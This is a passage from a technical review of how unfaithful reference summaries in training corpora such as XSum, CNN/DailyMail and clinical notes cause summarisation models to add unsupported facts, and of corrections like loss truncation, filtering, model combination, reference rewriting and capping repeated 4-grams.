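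Wrong targets did by far the most damage. On the question task, Llama-2 7B scored 85.7 after clean training. It scored 79.0 when 20% of the training answers were wrong, 52.2 at 30% and 73.9 at 40%. The higher score at 40% than at 30% suggests that chance variation between runs was large. With errors in the inputs instead, the model scored between 83.7 and 86.9. For summarisation, this supports the view that leftover page text is less harmful in the training articles than in the references.

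In translation, though, Llama-2 was hardly affected when 40% of its target sentences were unrelated to the source. Its score for overlap with reference translations fell from 51.95 to 50.37. The wrong sentences were random, like the errors that largely cancelled out in Peng and Jin's experiments. The clinicians' additions are more dangerous because they are plausible and fall into the same few types.

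### Do models invent facts anyway?

Another possible explanation is that language models make things up whatever their references contain. Seethakantha and colleagues' results give this some support. With only a prompt and no training on the clinicians' summaries, Llama-3.1-8B made 29 errors and GPT-5 made 36.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute such errors to frequent associations from pretraining. They described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked which one it was. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose wrongly in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases when the question offered only the names. Models made many of these errors despite correctly answering separate questions about the relevant facts. For example, a model may name Einstein when asked which of two physicists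 did *not* formulate special relativity, because his name appears so often with that theory in the pretraining data.

A summariser could pick the wrong first name for a cyclist in the same way. But Hu and colleagues tested question answering, and their mathematical account assumes that the prompt does not change the balance between the two candidates. A full article normally changes that balance by repeating the right names and facts.

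Pretraining cannot explain why the same model behaves differently after training on different references. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, BART trained on XSum wrote far fewer supported sentences about XSum articles than BART trained on CNN/DailyMail. Part of that gap comes from style, because XSum summaries reword the article more and rewording introduces errors of its own. Style is less able to explain Goyal and colleagues' result, since errors on XSum kept increasing after the rewording had levelled off. It is also less able to explain the difference Song and colleagues found when they compared two halves of one corpus, though that difference was small.

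In the clinical study, the prompted model made 29 errors and the fine-tuned model made 57. If the prompted model is a fair guide, about half of the fine-tuned model's errors would have occurred without fine-tuning, and the other half came from the clinicians' summaries. Seethakantha and colleagues also trained the same model to prefer drafts that it had revised after a program flagged unsupported statements, and the count fell to 15.

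## 2020 to 2026: filtering, reweighting and rewriting the training data

If models learn faults from their references, one remedy is to change the references or how much each one counts in training. Since 2020 researchers have tried dropping suspect pairs, combining models trained on good and bad pairs, and rewriting the references. Most of these methods reduce unsupported content on noisy corpora, but they usually leave fewer training pairs or produce less detailed summaries. Only a few experiments have tested them on cleaner corpora.

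### Dropping the references with the highest loss

Loss truncation relies on Kang and Hashimoto's finding that Gigaword headlines with unsupported facts have a higher log loss than sound ones. Training starts on all the pairs, because an untrained model's losses can't be used to identify faulty references. Faulty headlines are still useful at this stage, since most are fluent English. The program then records the losses of the last 10,000 pairs and finds the cutoff that a chosen fraction c of them exceed. It sets the loss of any pair above the cutoff to zero, so that the pair no longer changes the model.

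Kang and Hashimoto justify the method with the total variation (TV) distance, which depends on how well the best possible classifier could tell the model's texts from the references. It runs from 0 to 1. If a model handles 90% of the references perfectly and gives the other 10% zero probability, its log loss is infinite but its TV distance is only 0.1. They prove that

TV² ≤ ½ KL(remaining references, model) + 2c + c²,

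so training on the remaining references still limits the distance from the full set. This limit is informative only when c is small. In their headline experiments c was 0.6, which makes 2c + c² equal to 1.56, while a TV distance can never exceed 1. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

Setting c to 0.6 also discards many good references. Kang and Hashimoto had judged 35% of headlines faulty, so dropping 60% removed at least 25 sound headlines in every 100.

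Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline came from the article. The average rating was 3.79 for the truncated model, 3.51 for an ordinary model and 3.63 for the references. But the two models also chose their headlines differently. The truncated model generated many and kept one from the most probable tenth, while the ordinary model searched for the most likely headline, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truncation.

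In another comparison, where both models drew words at random according to their probabilities, truncation raised a quality score based on human judgements from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered a diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88. Adding the selection step raised quality to 0.92 but lowered diversity to 0.12.

### Do faulty references have a higher loss?

In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) tested the assumption behind loss truncation on five corpora. Besides CNN/DailyMail and XSum, they used three collections of simplified text: Cochrane (medical abstracts with plainer summaries), MedEasi (mostly medical sentences) and ASSET (general sentences that annotators had simplified). They counted a text as faulty if it contained a name, date, number or medical condition that a program couldn't find in the source. The losses in the table come from a BART model after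 one pass through the training data.

| Corpus | Faulty references per 100 | Loss of sound references | Loss of faulty references | Faulty outputs, ordinary training | Faulty outputs, loss truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEasi | 80 | 0.032 | 0.080 | 35.7% | 4.6% |
| Cochrane | 68 | 0.437 | 0.651 | 69.3% | 42.7% |
| ASSET | 14 | 0.034 | 0.055 | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 74 | 0.112 | 0.134 | 68.1% | 58.8% |
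| XSum | 83 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 76.9% | 72.6% |

Faulty references had a higher loss than sound ones in every corpus, but on XSum and CNN/DailyMail the losses of the two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them. The benefit of truncation was more closely related to the size of the loss gap than to the amount of noise. On MedEasi, where faulty references had two and a half times the loss of sound ones, truncation removed 87% of the faulty outputs. On XSum, the noisiest of the five corpora, faulty references had only a 14% higher loss, and truncation removed 6% of the faulty outputs.

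Word-level losses help to explain the XSum result. After training, unsupported names in XSum references had an average loss of 0.95, compared with 1.35 for supported names, so the unsupported names were easier to predict. Loss truncation catches faults that are hard to predict, but training on all the pairs first gives the model time to learn a pattern of faults, after which the loss on them is low.

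Goyal and colleagues had found the opposite for XSum, where unsupported words were less probable than supported ones throughout training. The results may differ because Flores and Cohan started from a BART model already trained on XSum.

Their counts of faulty texts are probably too high. They found that 74% of CNN/DailyMail references were faulty, while Tejaswin and colleagues, who checked by reading, found 18%. They also ran each experiment only once.

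Truncation can remove invented dates from summaries. Many Cochrane references give the date up to which the evidence is current, although the abstract doesn't mention one. After ordinary training, BART ended one summary with the claim that the evidence was up to date as of February 2019. The model trained with truncation left the date out. Flores and Cohan also tried basing the cutoff on the losses of names alone. This lowered the share of faulty outputs on Cochrane from 42.7% to 20.6%, but ROUGE-L fell from 37.6 to 21.8, so the summaries had probably lost other content as well as invented dates.

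### Filtering out faulty pairs

Filtering discards some pairs before training begins. One common rule removes any pair whose reference contains a name missing from the article. The share of pairs kept depends heavily on how the program matches names. Nan and colleagues applied such a rule in 2021 and kept 99% of CNN/DailyMail and 66% of XSum, according to *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams, Shing and colleagues, 2022). Flores and Cohan kept 65% and 54%.

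*CaPE* (Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) filtered XSum from 204,017 pairs to 50,270. When BART was trained on the filtered pairs, its ROUGE-1 fell from 45.70 to 41.66, and the share of the references' names that appeared in its summaries fell from 53.7% to 42.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because XSum references contain many names that a model can only guess. The rest may come from training on a quarter of the data.

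*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* measures the effect of size separately. Its filter uses three automatic checkers:

- BERTScore compares the meanings of words in the reference and the article.
- BARTScore measures how probable the reference is given the article.
- DAE splits the reference into pairs of grammatically linked words and judges whether the article supports each link.

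The filter drops every pair that any checker rates in the lowest quarter of the corpus. Because the checkers often reject the same pairs, 58% of XSum remained, compared with the 42% expected if their ratings were independent.

On XSum, BART scored 21.78 in ROUGE-2 with the full training set, 21.50 with the filtered set and 20.27 with a random sample the same size as the filtered set. The test pairs for ROUGE went through the same filter. Shrinking the training set at random therefore lowered ROUGE-2 by about 1.5 points, and choosing which pairs to drop recovered most of that loss. DAE's support score was 0.420 with the full set, 0.447 with the filtered set and 0.413 with the random sample.

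The gain in support is partly circular because DAE helped to choose the pairs, and the study had no human judges. It still goes further than the GEM benchmark, a collection of text generation tasks that includes a filtered XSum. The GEM team trained a classifier on the 500 pairs that Maynez and colleagues had annotated and used it to remove suspect pairs, but didn't compare models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions.

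A rule that always removes the worst quarter discards the same share of a clean corpus as of a noisy one. The three checkers rated CNN/DailyMail the most consistent of the three corpora tested, yet the filter removed 46% of it, more than it removed from XSum.

### Ignoring faulty words and sentences

Flores and Cohan tried a milder form of filtering, which deletes only the sentences with unsupported names and keeps the rest of the reference. This left 285,160 CNN/DailyMail pairs, compared with 187,465 when whole pairs were dropped. Deleting sentences reduced the share of faulty outputs from 68.1% to 32.0%, but dropping pairs reduced it only to 66.7%. It is unclear why the results differ so much, since neither training set contained any unsupported names that the program could detect.

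The other version, which Goyal and Durrett proposed in 2021, sets the loss to zero for unsupported words only. The model is no longer trained to predict those words, but it still receives them as context when it predicts the next word. Adams and colleagues found that on hospital notes, this masking reduced the share of unsupported medical terms in the summaries only slightly, from 36.8% to 33.8%.

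### Combining clean and noisy models

Choubey and colleagues wanted to use the noisy pairs as well. They train a base model on the whole corpus, then fine-tune one copy on the cleanest pairs (the expert) and another on the noisiest (the anti-expert). The final model has the parameters

θ = θ_base + α(θ_expert − θ_anti-expert).

Each θ is a model's full set of parameters, and α sets how far the base model moves. If a parameter is 0.50 in the base, 0.53 in the expert and 0.48 in the anti-expert, an α of 0.4 gives 0.52. If the expert and anti-expert differ mainly in how often they add unsupported content, subtracting their parameters isolates that difference and leaves general summarising skill unchanged. The final model is no slower than the base model because it has only one set of parameters.

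Choubey and colleagues chose α so that ROUGE-1 and the recall of names stayed within 1% of the base model's on the validation set. On XSum, the version with the best balance raised the share of names in the summaries that also appear in the article from 63.8% to 68.2%, while ROUGE-1 barely changed (45.34 to 45.14). A larger α raised the share to 74.3% but lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.8 points. Averaging in two copies fine-tuned on random subsets did not raise the share, so the gain came from the contrast between clean and noisy pairs.

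Human judges saw a much smaller difference. They compared the new summaries with the base model's for 100 XSum articles and rated 19 of the new ones more consistent with the article and 14 less consistent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### Rewriting the references

Adams and colleagues argue that filtering works mainly on large, fairly clean corpora. Adams's thesis, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), notes that almost every reference in hospital data has some unsupported content. The references in their data were doctors' accounts of a hospital stay, about 370 tokens long, and the source was every earlier note from that stay, about 7,550 tokens. Only 60% of the medical terms in the references appeared in the notes.

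They repaired these references one sentence at a time. A program matched each sentence with up to five sentences from the notes. It classed the sentence as supported if the notes contained all its medical terms and were close enough to it in meaning. This test found support for 41% of sentences. The other 59% needed rewriting, but nobody had written corrected versions for a model to learn from.

Adams and colleagues made training examples by using a model to damage reference sentences that the notes supported, swapping medical terms and regenerating deleted passages. They then trained another model to restore the original from the damaged sentence and the matching notes, with a penalty for producing unsupported versions. For each unsupported reference sentence, this model wrote ten candidates that copied different amounts from the notes, and a scoring program chose one. In one case, the reference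 says that a patient with a frequent cough received two cough medicines that the matching notes don't mention. The revision keeps the cough, drops the medicines and adds that she was on BiPAP, a breathing aid mentioned in the notes.

They then trained the same summariser on each version of the references. Recall here is the share of the references' supported terms that appear in the summary.

| Training references | Unsupported terms in the summaries | Recall of supported terms |
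|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Loss truncation | 36.3% | 47.4% |
| Filtered by support | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Each unsupported sentence replaced by the closest sentence in the notes | 5.4% | 52.4% |
| Rewritten, favouring close agreement with the notes | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Rewritten, favouring less copying | 5.6% | 57.1% |

Loss truncation did almost nothing. Adams and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the model never unlearned the habits it picked up in the opening phase of training. In the fourth row, a crude repair achieves most of the gain in faithfulness without a rewriting model, but the resulting summaries resembled raw notes, with section labels and long lists of readings.

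An experienced clinician rated summaries of ten hospital stays on a scale of 1 to 5. Consistency averaged 1.5 with the original references, 3.2 with filtering and 3.5 with rewriting. Fluency was 3.9 with the original references, 3.3 with filtering and 4.0 with rewriting. Rewriting lowered coherence from 3.5 to 2.7, which Adams and colleagues suspect is because revising sentences separately disturbs the order of the story. With one rater and ten stays, the differences in fluency and coherence are uncertain.

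### Faithful by copying

A summary that copies the article's sentences rarely contains unsupported content. Durmus, He and Diab (*FEQA*, 2020) observed that errors become more frequent as models reword more. A noise correction could therefore appear to work just by making a model copy more.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) sorted the training pairs of Gigaword and of WikiHow into four equal groups by coverage, meaning how much of the reference came from the article, and fine-tuned a BART model on each group. The four models form a curve that shows how faithful a model becomes simply by copying more. They also trained models with loss truncation and with masking of unsupported words. For each model, three people judged whether each of 200 summaries was faithful.

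| Model, trained on Gigaword | Coverage | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter that copies least | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Quarter that copies most | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All pairs, ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| All pairs, loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| All pairs, masking | 78.2% | 86.3% |

Truncation and masking each raised both faithfulness and copying, and both models fell slightly below the faithfulness-copying curve. On WikiHow, masking scored above the curve but truncation did not. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from copying.

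Their own figures for Gigaword don't fully support this. Between the two quarters that copy most, coverage rises by 13.3 points but faithfulness by only 2.5. At that rate, the truncated model's 3.4-point lead in coverage over the ordinary model accounts for about 0.6 points of its 3.8-point gain in faithfulness. The test does show that truncation offers no advantage over training on a well-chosen quarter of the corpus.

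The curve is also not a neutral comparison, because sorting references by coverage puts much of the unsupported content in the lowest quarter. The training data for the models in the higher quarters was therefore, in effect, filtered for noise.

In one WikiHow example, the article says a study should thoroughly describe any people who take part in it. The ordinary model generated "Describe who is involved in the study", and the truncated model generated "Describe people who take part in your study". Both are faithful. The second is closer to the article's wording, which matters only to someone who wants the text reworded.

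Ladhak and colleagues also built a system that partly avoids the trade-off. Each of the four quarter models writes a summary, and the system picks the one that copies least among those a trained checker accepts as faithful. On Gigaword this lowered coverage from 76.1% to 64.6% and kept faithfulness at 84.2%, slightly above the ordinary model's. The system needs four summarisers, and hundreds of human judgements to train the checker.

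### Small repaired sets for large models

Larger pretrained models need fewer examples, so people can correct the references by hand. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two medical students mark the unsupported passages in 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients. Labelling these and 100 model-written summaries took each student about 70 hours. The researchers then removed or replaced the marked passages and fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model, on either the 100 original summaries or the cleaned versions.

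The students labelled new summaries for 20 patients without knowing which model had written them. Unsupported or wrong statements fell from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary, while missing key facts (3.77 and 3.73) and length hardly changed, so the model did not become more faithful by leaving things out. Medical jargon rose from 1.05 to 1.68 items per summary, which is unwelcome in texts for patients. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the test covered 20 patients and the standard deviation was about two errors per summary.

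They also tested GPT-4 with five example summaries in its prompt instead of further training. It made 0.70 errors per summary with the original examples, 0.40 with the cleaned ones and 0.45 with none. For GPT-4, cleaning mostly undid harm that the faulty examples had caused. This fits the 2026 clinical study, where fine-tuning a model on clinicians' summaries doubled its errors compared with prompting alone.

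In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) discarded the reference summaries. Four open models summarised texts from CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SamSum, and GPT-4o marked any passage that the source text didn't support. In one chat, for example, Robert asks for the address of a balloon shop, but a model's summary says he provides it.

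Summaries without marks served as ordinary training targets. For each marked word, training added a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to that word. The penalty is 2.3 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.01, so training pushes p towards zero. An alternative method subtracted the parameter changes that a model learns from the marked summaries, much as Choubey and colleagues subtract their anti-expert.

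Both methods improved on a model trained only on the unmarked summaries. With Llama-3.1-8B, parameter subtraction raised AlignScore, an automatic measure of consistency, from 0.900 to 0.924 on CNN/DailyMail, from 0.900 to 0.928 on SamSum and from 0.906 to 0.935 on XSum. Huang and colleagues didn't have people judge the summaries, and they haven't established how reliable GPT-4o's marks are.

### Does the gain shrink as the corpus gets cleaner?

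Several of these studies report results for both XSum and the cleaner CNN/DailyMail. Each cell gives the result without the correction, then with it, except in the row for human judges.

| Correction | Measure | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss truncation (Flores and Cohan) | Summaries with an unsupported name (lower is better) | 76.9% → 72.6% | 68.1% → 58.8% |
| Filtering with three checkers (*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets*) | DAE support score | 0.420 → 0.447 | 0.900 → 0.907 |
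| Clean and noisy models (Choubey and colleagues) | Names found in the article | 63.8% → 68.2% | 98.4% → 98.9% |
| Clean and noisy models | Summaries with no unsupported word link | 34.8% → 40.6% | 75.0% → 83.0% |
| Clean and noisy models | Human judges, per 100 articles | 19 better, 14 worse | 6 better, 2 worse |
| Marked passages in model summaries (Huang and colleagues) | AlignScore | 0.906 → 0.935 | 0.900 → 0.924 |

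Filtering best fits the expected pattern of larger gains on noisier corpora. It raised the DAE score nearly four times as much on XSum as on CNN/DailyMail, and even more on XL-Sum, another noisy BBC corpus, from 0.470 to 0.512. On the cleaner CNN/DailyMail, the filter removed nearly half the pairs for very little gain, and it slightly lowered BLANC, which measures how much a summary helps a language model to understand the article.

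Combining clean and noisy models had mixed results on CNN/DailyMail. It barely increased the share of supported names, because 98.4% of names already appeared in the article. But the share of summaries with no unsupported link between words rose more than on XSum. The method can apparently still help with errors other than invented names, although human judges saw no difference in 92 of the 100 CNN/DailyMail summaries.

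Combining models removed 12% of the unsupported names on XSum and 27% on CNN/DailyMail, but CNN/DailyMail had very few to begin with. A user who has to check summaries will care more about the absolute reduction than the percentage.

Huang and colleagues' method corrects the models' own errors and doesn't depend on how noisy the references are, which is probably why its gain hardly varies between corpora. Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries with unsupported passages for 17% of CNN/DailyMail articles, 25% of XSum articles and 30% of SamSum chats, so SamSum, the corpus with purpose-written references, was the hardest of the three for the model.

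These experiments offer little evidence about clean corpora, because CNN/DailyMail is cleaner than XSum but still not clean. ASSET comes closest, with 14 faulty references per 100 by Flores and Cohan's count. Loss truncation lowered the share of faulty outputs on ASSET by 2.8 percentage points, but dropping the faulty pairs from the training data raised it from 17.0% to 22.3%. ASSET pairs single sentences with simpler versions, so these methods might have different effects on whole articles.

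### One set of models, two test sets

The choice of test references can change which method appears best. In *Leveraging Entailment Judgements in Cross-Lingual Summarisation*, Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) studied the summarisation of non-English Wikipedia articles into English, with reference summaries taken from the opening paragraph of the matching English page. They used an automatic checker to find unsupported sentences in the training references, then compared ordinary training with three corrections: dropping faulty pairs, masking faulty sentences, and lowering the probability of those sentences with the same type of penalty that Huang and colleagues later used. They scored every model on the full test set and on a subset with the most faithful references. The table gives ROUGE-L for two of the four language pairs.

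| Training | French–English, full test | French–English, faithful subset | Chinese–English, full test | Chinese–English, faithful subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.33 | 32.71 | 31.57 | 33.49 |
| Faulty pairs dropped | 31.27 | 32.93 | 31.46 | 33.59 |
| Faulty sentences masked | 31.23 | 32.92 | 31.36 | 33.45 |
| Faulty sentences penalised | 31.55 | 33.49 | 31.48 | 33.87 |

On the full Chinese–English test, ordinary training scores highest, and anyone who saw only that result would conclude that no correction was worth using. On the faithful subset, the penalty scores highest. For French–English, dropping faulty pairs looks slightly worse than ordinary training on the full test and slightly better on the subset. This pattern would be expected if the full test rewards unsupported content, but the margins are a few tenths of a point or less, and the checker that helped to choose the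 subset had also labelled the training data.

Three people also rated 20 French–English summaries from each model for faithfulness on a scale of 1 to 4. Ordinary training scored 2.10. Dropping faulty pairs raised the score only to 2.15, while masking raised it to 2.78 and the penalty to 2.96. The raters agreed weakly, but the gap between the best and worst methods was far wider than on either ROUGE test.

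## 2023: test summaries that repeat phrases from training

An average score over a test set combines references that a model could partly predict from its training data with references unlike anything in that data. Choubey and colleagues, at Salesforce, scored the two groups separately on XSum, CNN/DailyMail, WikiHow and SamSum. They then tested whether training on less repetitive references would help with the second group.

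The starting example is a news article reporting that a witness who can describe Donald Trump's reaction to the Capitol riot may testify before the House committee on the 6 January attack. BART, PEGASUS and BRIO, all trained on XSum, each wrote about the inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election instead. In BART's summary the witness is to testify in that inquiry, in PEGASUS's she has changed her lawyer, and in BRIO's the special counsel's investigation is about to return to public attention. The three errors are not fully independent, since BRIO's XSum version starts from PEGASUS. XSum's references mention the Russia investigation several times. For an article from XSum's own test set, the same guess would often be right, because the random split puts reports of the same affair in both the training and test sets.

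Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers*, had already measured how many summaries contain a run of four or more words that also appears in another summary of the same set. On XSum, 60% of the references did, compared with 85% of BART's summaries and 81% of PEGASUS's. On CNN/DailyMail, BART repeated itself most, partly because its summaries were longer, but it still did so when they limited its length. When they gave CNN/DailyMail articles to a BART trained on XSum, 16 of its summaries contained XSum's stock opening about letters from African journalists and credited the film-maker Farai Sevenzo, whose name appears nowhere in the CNN/DailyMail data.

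### Sorting the test articles

Choubey and colleagues list every distinct 4-gram (run of four words) in the training references. They then group the test articles by the percentage of 4-grams in each article's reference that are on the list. The group with the lowest overlap is the novel test subset. They chose 4-grams so that every group would contain enough articles.

*What is this Article about?* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2019), a longer account of XSum, quotes a reference that begins "Police have released CCTV images of a man they want to speak to" and continues with eight words about a racist assault on a Glasgow bus. The sentence has 21 words and so 18 4-grams, ten of them in the opening. If a police appeal in the training part opened with the same words, the overlap would be at least 56%. Another XSum reference, on what the DNA of a 45,000-year-old human revealed about interbreeding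 with Neanderthals, probably has an overlap close to zero.

The novel subset of XSum has 690 articles, about 6% of the test set, with an overlap of at most 5%. An average-length reference has twenty 4-grams, so at most one of them can also appear in the training data. The most similar subset has 819 articles, with an overlap above 70%. About 78% of XSum's test references have an overlap above 15%, compared with only 35% of SamSum's. The cutoff for "novel" varies by corpus, and on WikiHow it is 15%.

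### What the four measures count

ROUGE-2 measures the match with the reference. The other three measures count named entities:

- Entity precision is the share of the summary's entities that also occur in the article.
- Entity recall counts the entities that occur in the summary, the reference and the article. Choubey and colleagues define it as a share of the summary's entities, although "recall" normally means a share of the reference's.
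- Remembered entities are the share of the summary's entities that occur in the reference but not in the article.

Suppose again that the reference is "Mayor Ann Lee has opened a new bridge in Leeds" and that the article mentions Leeds but doesn't name the mayor.

| Summary | Entity precision | Remembered entities |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor has opened a new bridge in Leeds | 100% | 0% |
| Mayor Ann Lee has opened a new bridge in Leeds | 50% | 50% |
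| Mayor Tom Fox has opened a new bridge in Leeds | 50% | 0% |

The remembered share counts only correct guesses. A wrong guess lowers precision and leaves the remembered share at zero, so the two have to be read together. The term "remembered" also implies that the model learned the phrase from training references, but a model might supply Jean-Claude Juncker's first name from pretraining instead.

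### Scores rise with overlap

Every model that Choubey and colleagues tested had its lowest ROUGE-2 score on the novel subset, and scores rose with overlap. Models scored up to five times as high on the most similar subset as on the novel one in XSum, and about 1.5 times as high in CNN/DailyMail. BRIO's entity recall on CNN/DailyMail was more than ten points higher on the most similar subset than on the novel one.

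On XSum, entity recall rose with overlap up to about 35% and then fell, while the share of entities counted as remembered kept rising and entity precision kept falling. This is probably because the more formulaic XSum references also contain more names that the article lacks, so more of the models' matches are guesses. These patterns are almost absent on CNN/DailyMail because its models copy names from the article, and only about 0.6% of their entities count as remembered.

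WikiHow showed a similar pattern to the news corpora. On SamSum, ROUGE-2 and entity recall also rose with overlap, but the remembered share fell slightly. SamSum's references name speakers who appear in the chat, so a model has little to remember.

The breakdown changes how to interpret the gains of two systems that had raised the average score on XSum. REINA, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Training Data is More Valuable than You Think*, searches the training set for the articles that share the most distinctive words with the input. It then attaches their reference summaries to the input, during both training and testing. With PEGASUS as the base model, REINA scored 26.0 in ROUGE-2 on XSum, against 24.6 in the published PEGASUS results and 23.9 in Wang and colleagues' own rerun. They attribute the gain to the limits of a model's memory, since even a network with hundreds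 of millions of parameters can't store every pattern in its training data, and similar examples serve as a reminder.

On the novel subset of XSum, neither REINA nor BRIO beat PEGASUS. BRIO's gain was spread over the other subsets, while REINA's was largest where overlap was very high. REINA's remembered share more than tripled between the novel subset and the most similar one. Showing the model references from training helps when the new reference resembles them, and on XSum they also supply some names that the article doesn't contain. The average of 26.0 shows neither effect.

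### Capping repeated phrases

Choubey and colleagues' remedy is to limit how often any 4-gram may occur in the training references. They shuffle the training pairs, then add them one at a time to a new set, skipping any pair whose reference would push a 4-gram over the limit. They built three such sets for each limit, trained a BART model on each and averaged the results.

| Corpus | Tightest cap | Pairs kept | Loosest cap | Pairs kept | All pairs |
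|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 2 | 44,000 | 25 | 136,000 | 204,000 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 2 | 44,000 | 25 | 177,000 | 287,000 |
| WikiHow | 10 | 36,000 | 250 | 130,000 | 168,000 |
| SamSum | 1 | 5,700 | 5 | 11,100 | 14,700 |

The cap ignores the article. It would keep the reference about the jogger in Leigh-on-Sea if its wording were unusual enough, and it would drop a faithful summary of a police appeal that came too late in the random order. It therefore corrects for noise only where faults recur in the same words. It also removes a larger share of CNN/DailyMail (38% at a cap of 25) than of the noisier XSum (33%), probably because longer references have more 4-grams that can exceed the limit.

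On the novel subsets, models trained under the tightest cap reached up to 95% of the ROUGE-2 of a model trained on all the data, even though this cap discarded more than three-quarters of the pairs in XSum and CNN/DailyMail. The additional pairs mainly helped with test articles whose references resembled training references. On XSum, they also raised the remembered share and lowered entity precision. On the novel subset, precision fell as the cap loosened but the remembered share did not rise, so the added names were mostly wrong guesses.

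Loosening the cap also enlarges the training set, so Choubey and colleagues repeated the comparison with three sets of equal size: one from the tightest cap, one sampled at random, and one made up of the pairs with the most repeated 4-grams. On XSum, average ROUGE-2 was 18.33 with the capped set, 19.17 with the random one and 19.35 with the repetitive one. The order was the same on the other three corpora, but the capped set scored highest on the novel subsets of all four. So at a fixed size, repetitive references raise the average score but lower the score on unfamiliar articles.

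That trade-off depends on training and test references sharing stock phrases. Choubey and colleagues also trained BART on articles from Newsroom and the web collection C4 instead of the four corpora. They used the sentence that overlapped most with the rest of each article as its summary, much as PEGASUS does in pretraining. They then tested the models on all four corpora. This time, average ROUGE-2 was highest at a cap of 5 for Newsroom and 10 for C4, which kept less than a tenth of each source's articles, and it fell when they added more repetitive pairs. Entity precision fell each time they loosened the cap.

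### Capping only the ranking stage

A user with a fairly faithful corpus may not want to discard a third of it. For this case, Choubey and colleagues fine-tune on all the pairs and apply the cap only in BRIO's later stage, where the model learns to rank its own summaries by ROUGE. The next table gives average ROUGE-2 over the whole test set, using the tightest and loosest caps from the table above.

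| Ranking stage | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | WikiHow | SamSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest cap | 24.85 | 23.39 | 18.60 | 27.31 |
| Loosest cap | 24.99 | 23.79 | 19.16 | 27.72 |
| No cap | 25.31 | 23.73 | 19.34 | 27.90 |

With the loosest cap, the average dropped by 0.32 points on XSum and by 0.18 on WikiHow and SamSum, and rose by 0.06 on CNN/DailyMail. Choubey and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, and the CNN/DailyMail difference is too small to count as a gain. Average entity recall on CNN/DailyMail rose more clearly, from 63.49 to 64.65. Entity recall also improved for most subsets of XSum and all subsets of WikiHow, but on SamSum the uncapped model had the best entity recall.

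The paper describes the method as improving performance on novel articles while keeping average performance. That is a fair summary for CNN/DailyMail. On the other three corpora, average performance drops slightly, so ranking systems by the average alone would favour the uncapped version.

### Editing the articles

A remembered name that matches the reference could be a strength, as with Juncker, or a sign that the model is ignoring the article. To find out which, Choubey and colleagues changed the facts in XSum test articles. They listed the 2,000 entities that the training references mention most often and picked 50 that also occur in test references. They then edited the corresponding articles, replacing the fact or, where the article lacked it, adding a new version.

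In an article about *The Procession to Calvary*, a painting completed in 1602, the researchers changed the year to 1802. They counted a summary as correct if it dated the painting to the 19th century, as incorrect if it still said "17th Century", and as skipping the fact if it only called the painting old. They also added a reference to the 2021–22 season to an article about the ice hockey team Belfast Giants, and a model that wrote "2017-18 season" was wrong.

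| 4-gram cap in training | Correct | Skipped | Incorrect | Incorrect, as a share of summaries that state the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% | 41% |
| 5 | 35.7% | 35.7% | 28.7% | 45% |
| 10 | 40.3% | 30.7% | 29.0% | 42% |
| 25 | 45.0% | 26.3% | 28.7% | 39% |
| None | 34.3% | 29.7% | 36.0% | 51% |

The model with the tightest cap made the fewest mistakes, but largely because it often left the fact out. The last column, calculated from the others, excludes those omissions. On that measure the capped models are fairly close to one another, and the uncapped model is worse, getting the fact wrong about half the time it stated it. A cap of 25 gave the most correct answers and only a few more errors than the tighter caps.

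Each row covers 300 cases, but these come from 50 articles, each edited twice and summarised by three models, so the effective sample is smaller. The test is also a worst case because it uses frequent entities, whose names a model has had the most chance to learn. The uncapped model had 50% more pairs than the model with a cap of 25, so it is unclear whether repetition or some other property of the extra pairs caused the damage.

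Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, ran a larger test of this type on CNN/DailyMail as well as XSum. They found names that a pretrained model could predict without the article, and replaced each with another name of the same category throughout the article and the reference. Their main measure is the probability the summarisation model gives the original name when it has the original article, minus the probability it gives the new name when it has the edited article. The measure is zero if the model follows both articles equally well.

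When the replacements were fairly plausible under the pretrained model, PEGASUS scored 0.552 on XSum and 0.243 on CNN/DailyMail. A higher score means the model followed edits less readily, as it did when trained on XSum, the noisier corpus. Dropping training pairs with unsupported names lowered the scores to 0.495 and 0.188. Both reductions are about 0.055, so correcting for noise also helped on the less noisy corpus. Adding edited pairs to the training data had a much larger effect, cutting the score from 0.734 to 0.132 in a harder version of the XSum test, though it also lowered ROUGE-L by 0.7 points.

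### Novel articles or harder ones

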